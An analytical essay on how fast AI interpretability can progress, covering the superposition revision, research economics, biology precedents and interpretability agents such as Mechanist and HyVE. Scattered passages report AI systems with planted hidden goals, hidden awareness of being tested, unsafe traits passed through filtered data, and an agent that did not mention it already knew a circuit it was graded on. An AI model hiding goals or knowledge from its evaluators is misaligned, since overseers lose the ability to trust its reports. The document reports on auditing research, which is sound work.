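If Cammarata is right, the field misunderstood its central problem for six years. *Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. This was the only such circuit the team ever showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published since. InceptionV1's last layer was messy because of flaws in the network's design. When Cammarata retrained the network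 with ordinary improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

This resembles the period when biologists thought genes were probably made of protein. In both cases, a reasonable guess based on little evidence shaped what a whole field studied. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders aimed to undo a mixing that may have been mostly illusory. Difficult experiments didn't cause the delay, since InceptionV1 was public and anyone could have checked in 2020 whether later neurons used the car signal. People apparently had no reason to doubt the explanation, so this is a fairly pure case of idea time. In the invented science described earlier, each of the ten discoveries took three years of idea time. If each took six, ideas alone would take 60 years.

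The correction was quick. Cammarata published in October, and by the end of November there were two more supporting studies and one sceptical test on 23 models. In biology, the protein theory lasted for decades, and Avery's experiment did not convince everyone at once. AI developers deserve some of the credit, because they changed the design of networks to improve learning and accidentally made them easier to understand.

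Superposition may also still play a smaller role. A large model has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' contributions must overlap there even if each neuron has a single job. The toy case with three features and two neurons is still mathematically valid, and researchers studying the residual stream may still need tools that separate mixed signals. If the revision holds, though, they could start with the neurons instead, which Cammarata expects to let AI agents run experiments rapidly. This would be the second change of basic unit in six years. That is fast for a science, but it may not be fast enough to meet a 2029 deadline.

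The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest could bring money and staff, but it isn't evidence about neurons.

### Can Anthropic meet its 2027 goal?

Amodei's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is either four weeks or almost thirteen months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or end of that year. The first part of the goal, detecting problems in real models, has clearly happened. Anthropic used its tools to find hidden awareness of tests in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and its team now uses interpretability to investigate incidents.

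Interpretability has also progressed on harder tests. In 2025 researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other teams tried to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the experiment but notes that the investigators had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. A year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a similar task and found that those equipped with the new English descriptions could succeed without the training data. That removes an important shortcut, though researchers had again built the faulty model on purpose.

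The evidence for "reliably" and "most" is much weaker. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers have labelled examples of harmful text, but they won't have any for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, which is where interpretability would matter most. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it, a problem that ordinary tests could miss.

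Nobody knows what fraction of a model's problems these methods find, because nobody has a full list of the problems. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the tools have to improve just to find as much as before. On this evidence, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if the deadline is the start of 2027, and will more likely than not miss it if the deadline is the end of that year. The most direct way to prove that estimate wrong would be a blind trial on current models, with many kinds of planted faults and a count of the misses and false alarms.

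## Have money, numbers or AI ever made biology go faster?

At its present pace, interpretability will probably miss the earliest deadlines, but the pace could change. Biology took a century with the people, money and instruments it had. A field with more of all three might do similar work sooner. Amodei has forecast that AI will soon speed up biology about tenfold. Economists have tried to measure how much faster research goes when more people do it, and people have spent heavily or used AI to speed up work in several areas of biology.

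### What ten times as many researchers would buy

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting it to data. In words and symbols it is

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ / A^β

A is the stock of past ideas, which economists measure by what the ideas make possible, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. S is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

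The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when there are more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ten times as many researchers make progress 10^λ times as fast, which is 3.2 times if λ is 0.5 and 5.6 times if λ is 0.75.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas, A, grows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. When A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by 13% for chips and by about 90% for the economy.

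Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern nearly everywhere they looked. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it did at the start. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold. Growth per unit of effort halves every 13 years on average, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

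Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 rather than estimating it. They noted that economists have no agreed value for it and checked that their main results hold at 3/4. λ is hard to measure because a low λ and a high β both make output per researcher fall as a field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if λ is 3/4, crowding caused some of the decline that Bloom and colleagues attributed to ideas getting harder to find.

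Other estimates are lower. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found strong diminishing returns, with an average λ of only about 0.2, though the figure tends to be higher in studies that count people instead of money. At 0.2, ten times as many researchers would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues add that the data often can't rule out a λ of zero, presumably because the data are limited and not because extra researchers make no difference. The values 0.5 and 0.75 are reasonable guesses, not measurements. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower when a field expands suddenly, as it would have to when racing to meet a deadline, than when it grows over decades.

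The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as research employed a growing share of the workforce. Some of the apparent decline in productivity would then come from hiring less able researchers, and that part should stop when the share stops growing. This is mildly good news for interpretability, a field so small that it could probably grow tenfold before running short of strong candidates.

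Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a more basic objection. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection matters most for the sequence version of the timescale argument, because if a field needs a new concept before it can advance, very few people may be able to come up with it.

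### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is probably the best evidence that money can speed up biology. The American government began it in 1990 as a 15-year plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*, annual American spending rose from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003 and totaled about $3.8 billion, only part of which paid for sequencing. The department's *Research Goals* reports that progress was so fast that the managers had to revise their first five-year plan in 1993. They had a rough draft in June 2000, a year early. NHGRI, the American genome institute, says the finished sequence came two years ahead of schedule and cost less than the original estimate.

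The price of sequencing then kept falling. Reading one human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, according to Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*.

Biologists learned what the sequence means far more slowly. When a team of 99 scientists filled the remaining gaps in 2021, Axios' *Diving into the genome's uncharted territories* (2021) reported that deciphering human DNA had only just begun. Gates, Gysi and colleagues, in *A wealth of discovery built on the Human Genome Project*, found that research still concentrated on a few "superstar" genes. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose functions nobody knows. McCarty adds that the only way to find out whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene is to try it.

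Interpretability's nearest equivalents to the genome are its catalogues of features and neuron descriptions. More computing power will produce these catalogues faster, but the genome project suggests that understanding how the entries work together could still take a long time afterwards.

### Drug discovery

Pharmaceutical research got much better tools and much more money, but its output per dollar fell for decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law (the steady doubling of chip density). Bloom and colleagues found that the industry's research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly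 recovered, for an overall decline of fivefold.

β explains part of this, since companies found many of the easier drugs first, and the cost of trials explains another part. In a 2022 commentary quoted by the blog Nintil, Scannell and colleagues also blame the choice of methods. They argue that companies often adopted screening methods because they were fast and cheap, and overlooked how poorly the results predicted what would happen in patients. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in live animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they tested about ten million against isolated targets, usually single proteins, and found fewer useful drugs.

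The same mistake is easy to make in interpretability, where experiments are even cheaper. For instance, having ten times as many people work on reducing the error of DeepMind's sparse autoencoders might not have made the features any more useful.

Medical research offers one hopeful precedent for a young field. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life each published cancer trial saved per 100,000 people. The number rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that ideas in some areas become easier to find before they become harder. Interpretability may still be at the stage where ideas are becoming easier to find. If so, the equation above is too pessimistic, because it keeps β constant.

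### AlphaFold and protein structures

A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can attach to. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every human protein. According to the AI publication Transformer, laboratories had needed about 50 years to do half as much.

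When an early version of AlphaFold won the field's prediction contest in 2018, DeepMind's team had about ten people, with little background in the subject. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, quoted by Nintil, estimated that perhaps a few hundred academic researchers were working on the problem. No value of λ describes that result, because the smaller group won by using a different method.

DeepMind also had an unusually suitable problem. For decades, scientists had deposited the protein structures they measured in the Protein Data Bank, a shared collection with a standard format. DeepMind knew exactly what a correct answer would look like, and laboratories could check the predictions. AlphaFold learned from the 50 years of slow experiments, so it did not really replace them.

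It also did little to shorten the path to a new medicine. AlQuraishi expected little change in drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, when companies test what a drug does to a living body. Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market.

Interpretability has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. To train an AlphaFold for circuits, researchers would need thousands of networks whose correct explanations they already knew. They can build small networks with known mechanisms, but nobody knows how well lessons from them would carry over to large language models.

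It's also unclear whether prediction alone would be enough. Jacob Kimmel (2026), in *The new era of predictive biology*, argues that biologists can now skip much of the cataloguing of parts and train models to predict the results of experiments directly. He considers predicting what a system will do a way of understanding it. That could be a great help in biology, where there are about 10^60 possible DNA sequences of 100 letters, too many to test. But anyone with access to a trained network can already see exactly what it does on any input they try, by running it. Interpretability researchers want to know why it behaves as it does, and what it might do in situations nobody has thought to try.

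### The wiring of the fly

Researchers took 15 years to map the worm's 302 neurons by hand, or about 20 neurons a year. At that rate, the roughly 139,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain would have taken about 7,000 years. Researchers finished that map in 2024, six years after a team published a full set of electron microscope images of one fly's brain. Software traced the neurons through the images, and hundreds of scientists and volunteers worked an estimated 33 person-years to correct its mistakes.

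This is the clearest speed-up of the four, and it came mostly from AI. AI has not yet produced a similar speed-up in explaining the map.

| Case | Dates and cost | What got faster | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 1990 to 2003, about $3.8 billion in American spending from 1988 | Reading DNA | Learning what most of it does |
| Drug discovery | 1970 to 2014, research effort up ninefold | Screening compounds | Approvals per unit of effort, down fivefold |
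| AlphaFold | 2018 to 2021, about ten researchers at first, using decades of earlier data | Predicting protein shapes | Testing medicines in people |
| Fly wiring | 2018 to 2024, about 33 person-years of corrections | Tracing neurons | Explaining what the circuits do |

In the three successes, people knew from the start what the finished product would look like, and they could check each piece as they went. Money and AI worked very well on such problems. None of the cases shows them shortening the search for a new concept, but that is weak evidence that they can't. Biologists trying to explain a gene or a circuit also have to wait for slow experiments, and the history doesn't separate that delay from the time spent searching for a concept. Interpretability researchers avoid most of the wait for experiments.

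### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that "AI-enabled biology and medicine" will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That is a speed-up of about ten times, though pairing the extremes gives a range of 5 to 20. Amodei did not think intelligence alone would be enough. As McCarty quotes the essay, the main difficulties are data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things, and clinical trials add human delays later. Amodei's optimism rests partly on general-purpose tools such as CRISPR, which he thinks account for more than half of progress in biology. More intelligence might produce such tools more often.

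Biologists' replies mostly concern physical obstacles. McCarty thinks slow experiments are probably the biggest obstacle in all of biology. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. One London laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket. An AI that couldn't see and handle the equipment would have struggled to notice this. McCarty also expects any simulation of a whole cell to need far better measurements than biologists have, because most methods capture a cell at a single moment.

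Other delays can't be engineered away. Kimmel, who runs a company that works on ageing, told Transformer that nobody will ever be able to measure the lifespans of primates at scale. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it quicker to prove it works. If the test is whether patients are still in remission after five years, the trial takes at least five years.

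Almost all of this applies to biology but not to neural networks, where experiments are fast. If AI sped up interpretability tenfold for ten years, the field would make the equivalent of 100 years of progress in biology. That is nearly as long as the longest interval considered earlier, the 113 years from the isolation of DNA to insulin made by bacteria. The objection about missing data applies best to neural networks, because interpretability also lacks a large set of known answers.

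At the end of 2026 it's too early to judge the forecast. Its 5 to 10 years start with the arrival of very powerful AI, which Amodei thought could come as early as 2026, so they have only just begun, if at all. The early results in medicine are thin, and Amodei acknowledged in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". In the same year AI transformed mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow. This contrast is roughly what we would expect if the biologists are right. Interpretability experiments are closer in speed to mathematics than to biology, but the field has nothing like a proof checker to confirm that an explanation is right.

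### How much room interpretability has to grow

The United States alone has more than 500,000 life science researchers, according to McCarty. Nanda estimates that interpretability has a couple of hundred people in all, so the ratio is about 2,500 to one. With a λ of 0.5, a field that grew 2,500-fold would progress 50 times as fast.

Nobody publishes a total for spending on interpretability. If each of 200 researchers costs $1 million a year, including computing, the field spends $200 million a year. That is less than half of what the American government spent on the genome project in 2003, before adjusting for inflation. Investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to Transformer. That is about $14 billion a year, 70 times the estimate for interpretability, and it covers only one part of biology. The US National Institutes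 of Health spends roughly $48 billion a year.

So there is plenty of room, but it takes time to fill. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose interpretability doubles every year from 200 people, and that those 200 now make a year of biology's progress per year. Over three years, the field would then make

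1 + 2^λ + 4^λ

years of progress. Suppose also that it stops growing in the fifth year, at 3,200 people. The results are:

| λ | Speed with ten times the researchers | Years of progress in 3 years | Years of progress in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 3.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4.4 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 5.5 | 58 |
| 1 | 10 times | 7 | 111 |

Recruitment is a good response to a deadline in the mid-2030s, but not to one in 2029. If interpretability is following the route from the double helix to insulin, it had 23 years of progress left to make at the end of 2026. Growth in the field would cover that within ten years if λ is 0.5 or more, but not if it is 0.2. The route from the isolation of DNA to insulin has 107 years left, which growth would cover in ten years only if λ is close to 1. In three years, growth would not cover even the 23 years at any value of λ in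 the table.

These calculations leave out β, so they are too optimistic if the remaining discoveries are harder than the ones so far. They could be too pessimistic if easy experiments already let 200 people go faster than biologists did. They also count everyone in the field as looking for its missing concepts. If new recruits follow the Anthropic and DeepMind teams towards work that produces useful results soon, the field could grow several times over without many more people looking for those concepts.

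## Can AI systems do interpretability research?

Companies can copy software much faster than they can recruit and train researchers, so several groups have built interpretability agents, which are AI systems that plan and run interpretability experiments and write up the results with little human help. The time these agents could save depends on which parts of the work they can do. An agent that only ran experiments would save little time, because experiments on networks are already fast and it would barely reduce the time needed to come up with ideas.

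### From labels to experiments

Researchers automated the labelling of neurons and features first. The method Barez and colleagues describe largely follows OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron or feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model uses only the description to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity, so a description that merely sounds sensible should score badly.

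This method can cover millions of features, but the model that writes the description can't gather more evidence. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example from one of Google's Gemma 2 models. The automatic label for one feature was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and left out that the feature was responding to informal French. A person could have found this out by testing the feature on French text about cooking and English text about computers.

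Algorithms can also find circuits. One called ACDC works through the connections between a network's parts, interferes with each in turn, and discards those that make little difference to the behaviour under study. This takes a great many runs. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing a part's activity instead of measuring it:

change in output ≈ (new activity − old activity) × slope

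The slope is how fast the output changes as the activity rises. A computer can work out the slopes for all the parts in a few passes, though the estimate can miss effects that later layers cancel or amplify. Both methods produce a list of parts and connections without saying what any of them do. That explanation "remains largely manual", according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

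Agents are an attempt to automate the explanation too. Because an agent chooses its own experiments, it can try the French recipe.

### How Mechanist works

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system meant to cover the whole research process. A person supplies a topic, such as making language models safer, and a coordinating program passes the work between four agents. In the published case studies, all four ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

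1. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work, and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and proposes a mechanism.
2. The experiment agent chooses the data, models and measurements. It draws on a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with working code and notes on how it tends to fail, and does a small trial before the full run.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from experiments that actually finished. If the results support the hypothesis, it tests whether they hold with other methods, data or models.
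4. If they don't hold, the iteration agent uses this feedback and a separate review by GPT-5.4 to decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. The loop ends when the results are solid or the budget runs out.

In one case study, Mechanist studied how language models handle other people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may say that the match really is there. Or it may make the opposite mistake and say James thinks it is in New Jersey, the real location. Mechanist hypothesised that two processes inside the model interfere with each other. To test this, it took Pythia, a family of small open models, and ranked their attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) by how much they mattered for questions about beliefs and for questions about facts.

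In the version with a billion parameters, switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on questions about reality at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James's belief to 100%. Switching off random heads did very little. Mechanist then found similar heads in a second family of models and used saved copies from Pythia's training to show that the heads became important as the abilities appeared.

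This is good work by the field's usual standards, with a clear prediction, a control and a replication. But it may not matter much for current models. When Mechanist amplified the relevant heads to correct the mistakes, the net gain was 15.3% in the smallest Pythia model it tested and 3.5% in the largest, which has only 2.8 billion parameters.

Another of its findings is less certain. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a "student" model on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% for an untrained copy. Wang and colleagues see this as a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits from data that doesn't mention them. Studies of the effect normally start teacher and student from the same base model. The paper's main text describes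 them that way, but its appendix lists an older model as the teacher. If the appendix is right, subliminal learning is a less likely explanation, and GPT-4o may simply have missed some of the unsafe advice.

Wang and colleagues also gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers themselves, and had it design experiments to test them. Three human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on each of four aspects, including experimental design and analysis. Those scores were roughly 9 to 13% higher than those of Claude Code, a general programming agent that sometimes used a different method from the one the experiment needed. The result is impressive, but all the claims came from published papers, so we can learn little from the test about how often Mechanist would confirm a false claim.

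### Tests with known answers

The cleanest way to grade an agent is to give it a network whose workings are already known. Khan and colleagues did this in June with 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow simple programs. One program reports the fraction of letters so far that are x, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the network trained to follow it, one part detects the x's and another computes the fraction. The agent receives some inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's parts, and has to work out what each part does and what the whole network is for.

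Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a role for it, and then interferes with the part to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. They ran it on four language models, and tried three of them on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers:

| Model running HyVE | Networks whose purpose it identified | Quality of its test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Llama parts explained correctly (of 10) |
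|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1.41 | 80% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 0.71 | 62% | not tried |

The three stronger models had little trouble forming hypotheses. In a sample that people checked by hand, nearly all of their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. They mostly failed later, when they had to test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't get them to run, while Claude's code nearly always ran but its plans had more gaps.

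Gemini's scores are the most worrying because it did best on the small networks and worst on the real one. On the real network, it often assumed that a part caused the answer because the answer was visible there. The small networks may have hidden this weakness because their purpose is fairly easy to guess. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the networks. On a subset of 31, Claude Code identified as many as HyVE did using the same language model, but it had interfered with the network in only 15 of those cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

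Tan, He and colleagues set a narrower task in *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026). An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 that a sparse autoencoder found in one layer of a Gemma 2 model. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features respond, and submits one. Tan and colleagues compare that feature with one chosen by human experts. They score how prominently it responds to the concept, how little it responds to near misses such as English sentences about Portugal, and how strongly it steers the model. To measure steering, they amplify the feature and have another model rate from 0 to 4 how much the output expresses the concept. A rise in the average rating from 0.5 to 2.5 would score 50 out of 100.

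Ten agents each tried 20 concepts three times. The best, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65.4, while the experts' features scored 85.6. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at avoiding near misses (the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts 98.9) but far behind on steering (31.5 and 57.8).

The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They could measure a feature's activity but could not try steering with it before submitting it, and some of the experts' features came from a public list of features known to steer well. The agents' mistakes in reading results are harder to excuse. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched sentences, then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). The same model read its results correctly in the search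 for a cat feature, where it rejected a promising candidate that responded even more strongly to the phrase "copycat killer" because the feature was detecting the letters and not the animal.

Running more experiments didn't make up for this. Kimi K3 came first with about five requests for data per task, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 and came sixth. General ability mattered more, since the agents' ranking closely followed their ranking on a broad index of AI performance. Stronger models are already out and would presumably do better.

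In May, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reported that experiments also improve labels. Their agent starts from an ordinary automatic label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, and revises the label based on the results, up to four times. They then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4.

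These percentages are much less impressive than they look, because a revision would come first 80% of the time if the original label and the four revisions were all equally good. Gemini and Claude scored close to that, and GPT-4o mini scored below it. The individual cases are better evidence. The agent corrected the label that had missed the French, and in another kind of network it found neurons that researchers had already identified by hand.

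### When agreement with experts misleads

Nobody has the source program for an ordinary language model, so researchers often grade an agent by whether it agrees with published human explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in March 2026 (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*) and then investigated why the scores looked good. They took circuits from six published analyses and asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each part does. The agent used its tools about 14 times per part, over four or five rounds. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' explanations the agent's answer matched.

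The agent did reasonably well, but no better than a much simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered in one go. The agent's extra experiments may have been useless, or comparing its answers with the experts' may have been a poor way to detect the experiments' value. Haklay and colleagues found several problems with comparing answers this way.

The experts may be wrong, in which case an agent that accurately reported its findings would lose marks. An earlier study had described one attention head in a Pythia model as looking at the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them.

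Claude had also seen at least some of the answers before. The best-known circuit in the field completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their functions. Nobody reading its reports would have suspected that it already knew the circuit, because it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, had mostly used different terms from the original paper, and hadn't scored perfectly.

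Because few circuits have been studied well, an AI system can often match the published account with a good guess, without having memorised it. Claude could suggest something close to the published algorithm for a task about which object is in which box without seeing any data.

These problems have partial fixes. Khan and colleagues left the famous circuit out of their test and chose a Llama circuit published after the models' reported training cut-offs. Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones, reasoning that this would barely affect an agent working from memory. Scores barely fell until more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, and then fell sharply. This suggests the agent was using the evidence to some extent, but it doesn't rule out that memory helped when less of the mixture was shuffled.

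They also devised a test that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should change the model's predictions very little. The researchers swap the weights that decide which words a head looks at, then separately the weights that decide what it passes on, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. An agent that has sorted the heads correctly should have put each one in a group that is closer to it than any other group. For a head at average distance a from its own group and b from the nearest other group, the score is

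s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a head in the wrong group scores below zero. The experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, depending on the task. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent's groups were therefore better than random but usually worse than the experts'. The test is a useful start, but it only checks the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

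### Do tools for reading a model's insides help agents?

An interpretability agent can also study a model by changing the prompt and seeing what happens, which is a strong alternative to looking inside the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an agent that looks for odd behaviour and investigates it in this way. In one case, the model Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that a function in a short program returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake. An investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

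Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these investigations to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (the method that describes activity in English), or an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

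The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder produced a cause-and-effect statement in only 0.6% of cases.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose agents used English descriptions to uncover hidden goals. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted goals are unusually easy to find because they show up as concepts absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. They also found that, in four cases where the natural language autoencoder had helped explain real behaviour, Claude could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

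Other tests gave similar results, with exceptions. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents tried to find behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Tools that read internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% for one type of model and made little difference for another. Even at their best, they did worse than the leading tools that only converse with the model. *Pando* (2026) reports that prompting matched or beat every internal tool when a model explained its decisions honestly. When the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, the paper singles out gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the output, as an exception. This exception matters for safety because a deceptive model wouldn't explain itself honestly.

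Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviour that a change of prompt could explain, where internal tools are least necessary. They let the agents read internal activity but not alter it, and didn't try circuit tracing. The result therefore doesn't show that looking inside is pointless, but it does mean that giving current tools to thousands of agents may not produce much more understanding. Barez and colleagues list the problem as an open challenge.

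### What people still have to do

Researchers already use agents for interpretability, within limits. In *You and your research agent*, a 2025 article cited by Khan and colleagues, Goodfire researchers shared practical lessons from using agents for open-ended interpretability experiments. Goodfire has since had agents write its neuron descriptions. Wang and colleagues say Mechanist can run on its own, but they recommend that people set the goals and decide what counts as success. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants and keeping their failed experiments visible, so that a person can tell whether an explanation has been tested or only sounds plausible.

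Barez and colleagues warn that if one model labels every feature, it can repeat the same mistake throughout, and that people may trust the results too much because they are tidy and numerous. They suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5%, without knowing which explanations the system has already flagged. For Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million features, a 5% sample would be 1.5 million explanations. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

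A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate the error rate. Checking 400 randomly chosen explanations would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true rate. But researchers still wouldn't know which of the unchecked explanations were wrong, and for safety a single mislabelled feature could matter more than the overall error rate.

Agents are therefore strongest at the early and repetitive parts of the work. They read the literature, propose reasonable hypotheses, write good comparison texts and run experiments very cheaply. They are less reliable at judging what a result means and at showing that one thing causes another. Both weaknesses will probably shrink as models improve, since the better models in these tests already make fewer such mistakes. But without automatic verification, people will still have to find the remaining mistakes.

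### Has an agent supplied a new concept?

The sequence version of the timescale argument depends on new ideas, which most of these tests couldn't detect. Tan and colleagues tell the agent which concept to look for. Khan, Haklay and their colleagues give the agent a circuit that somebody has already found. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can search for features by itself, but only if it has texts sorted into groups, such as French and Spanish.

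Mechanist comes closest with its work on belief. The heads it found and its account of how they develop during training both appear to be new. But the distinction between what is true and what somebody thinks is true came from research on how people understand other minds, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists had already named both mistakes the models make. It is also unclear from the paper whether the agent or a researcher first thought of applying the distinction.

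Wang and colleagues compared the originality of hypotheses from Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist. Mechanist's scored highest, but the only judge was another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that Mechanist's proposals became less varied without its database of interpretability studies. Variety is useful, but it doesn't show that any of the hypotheses are correct.

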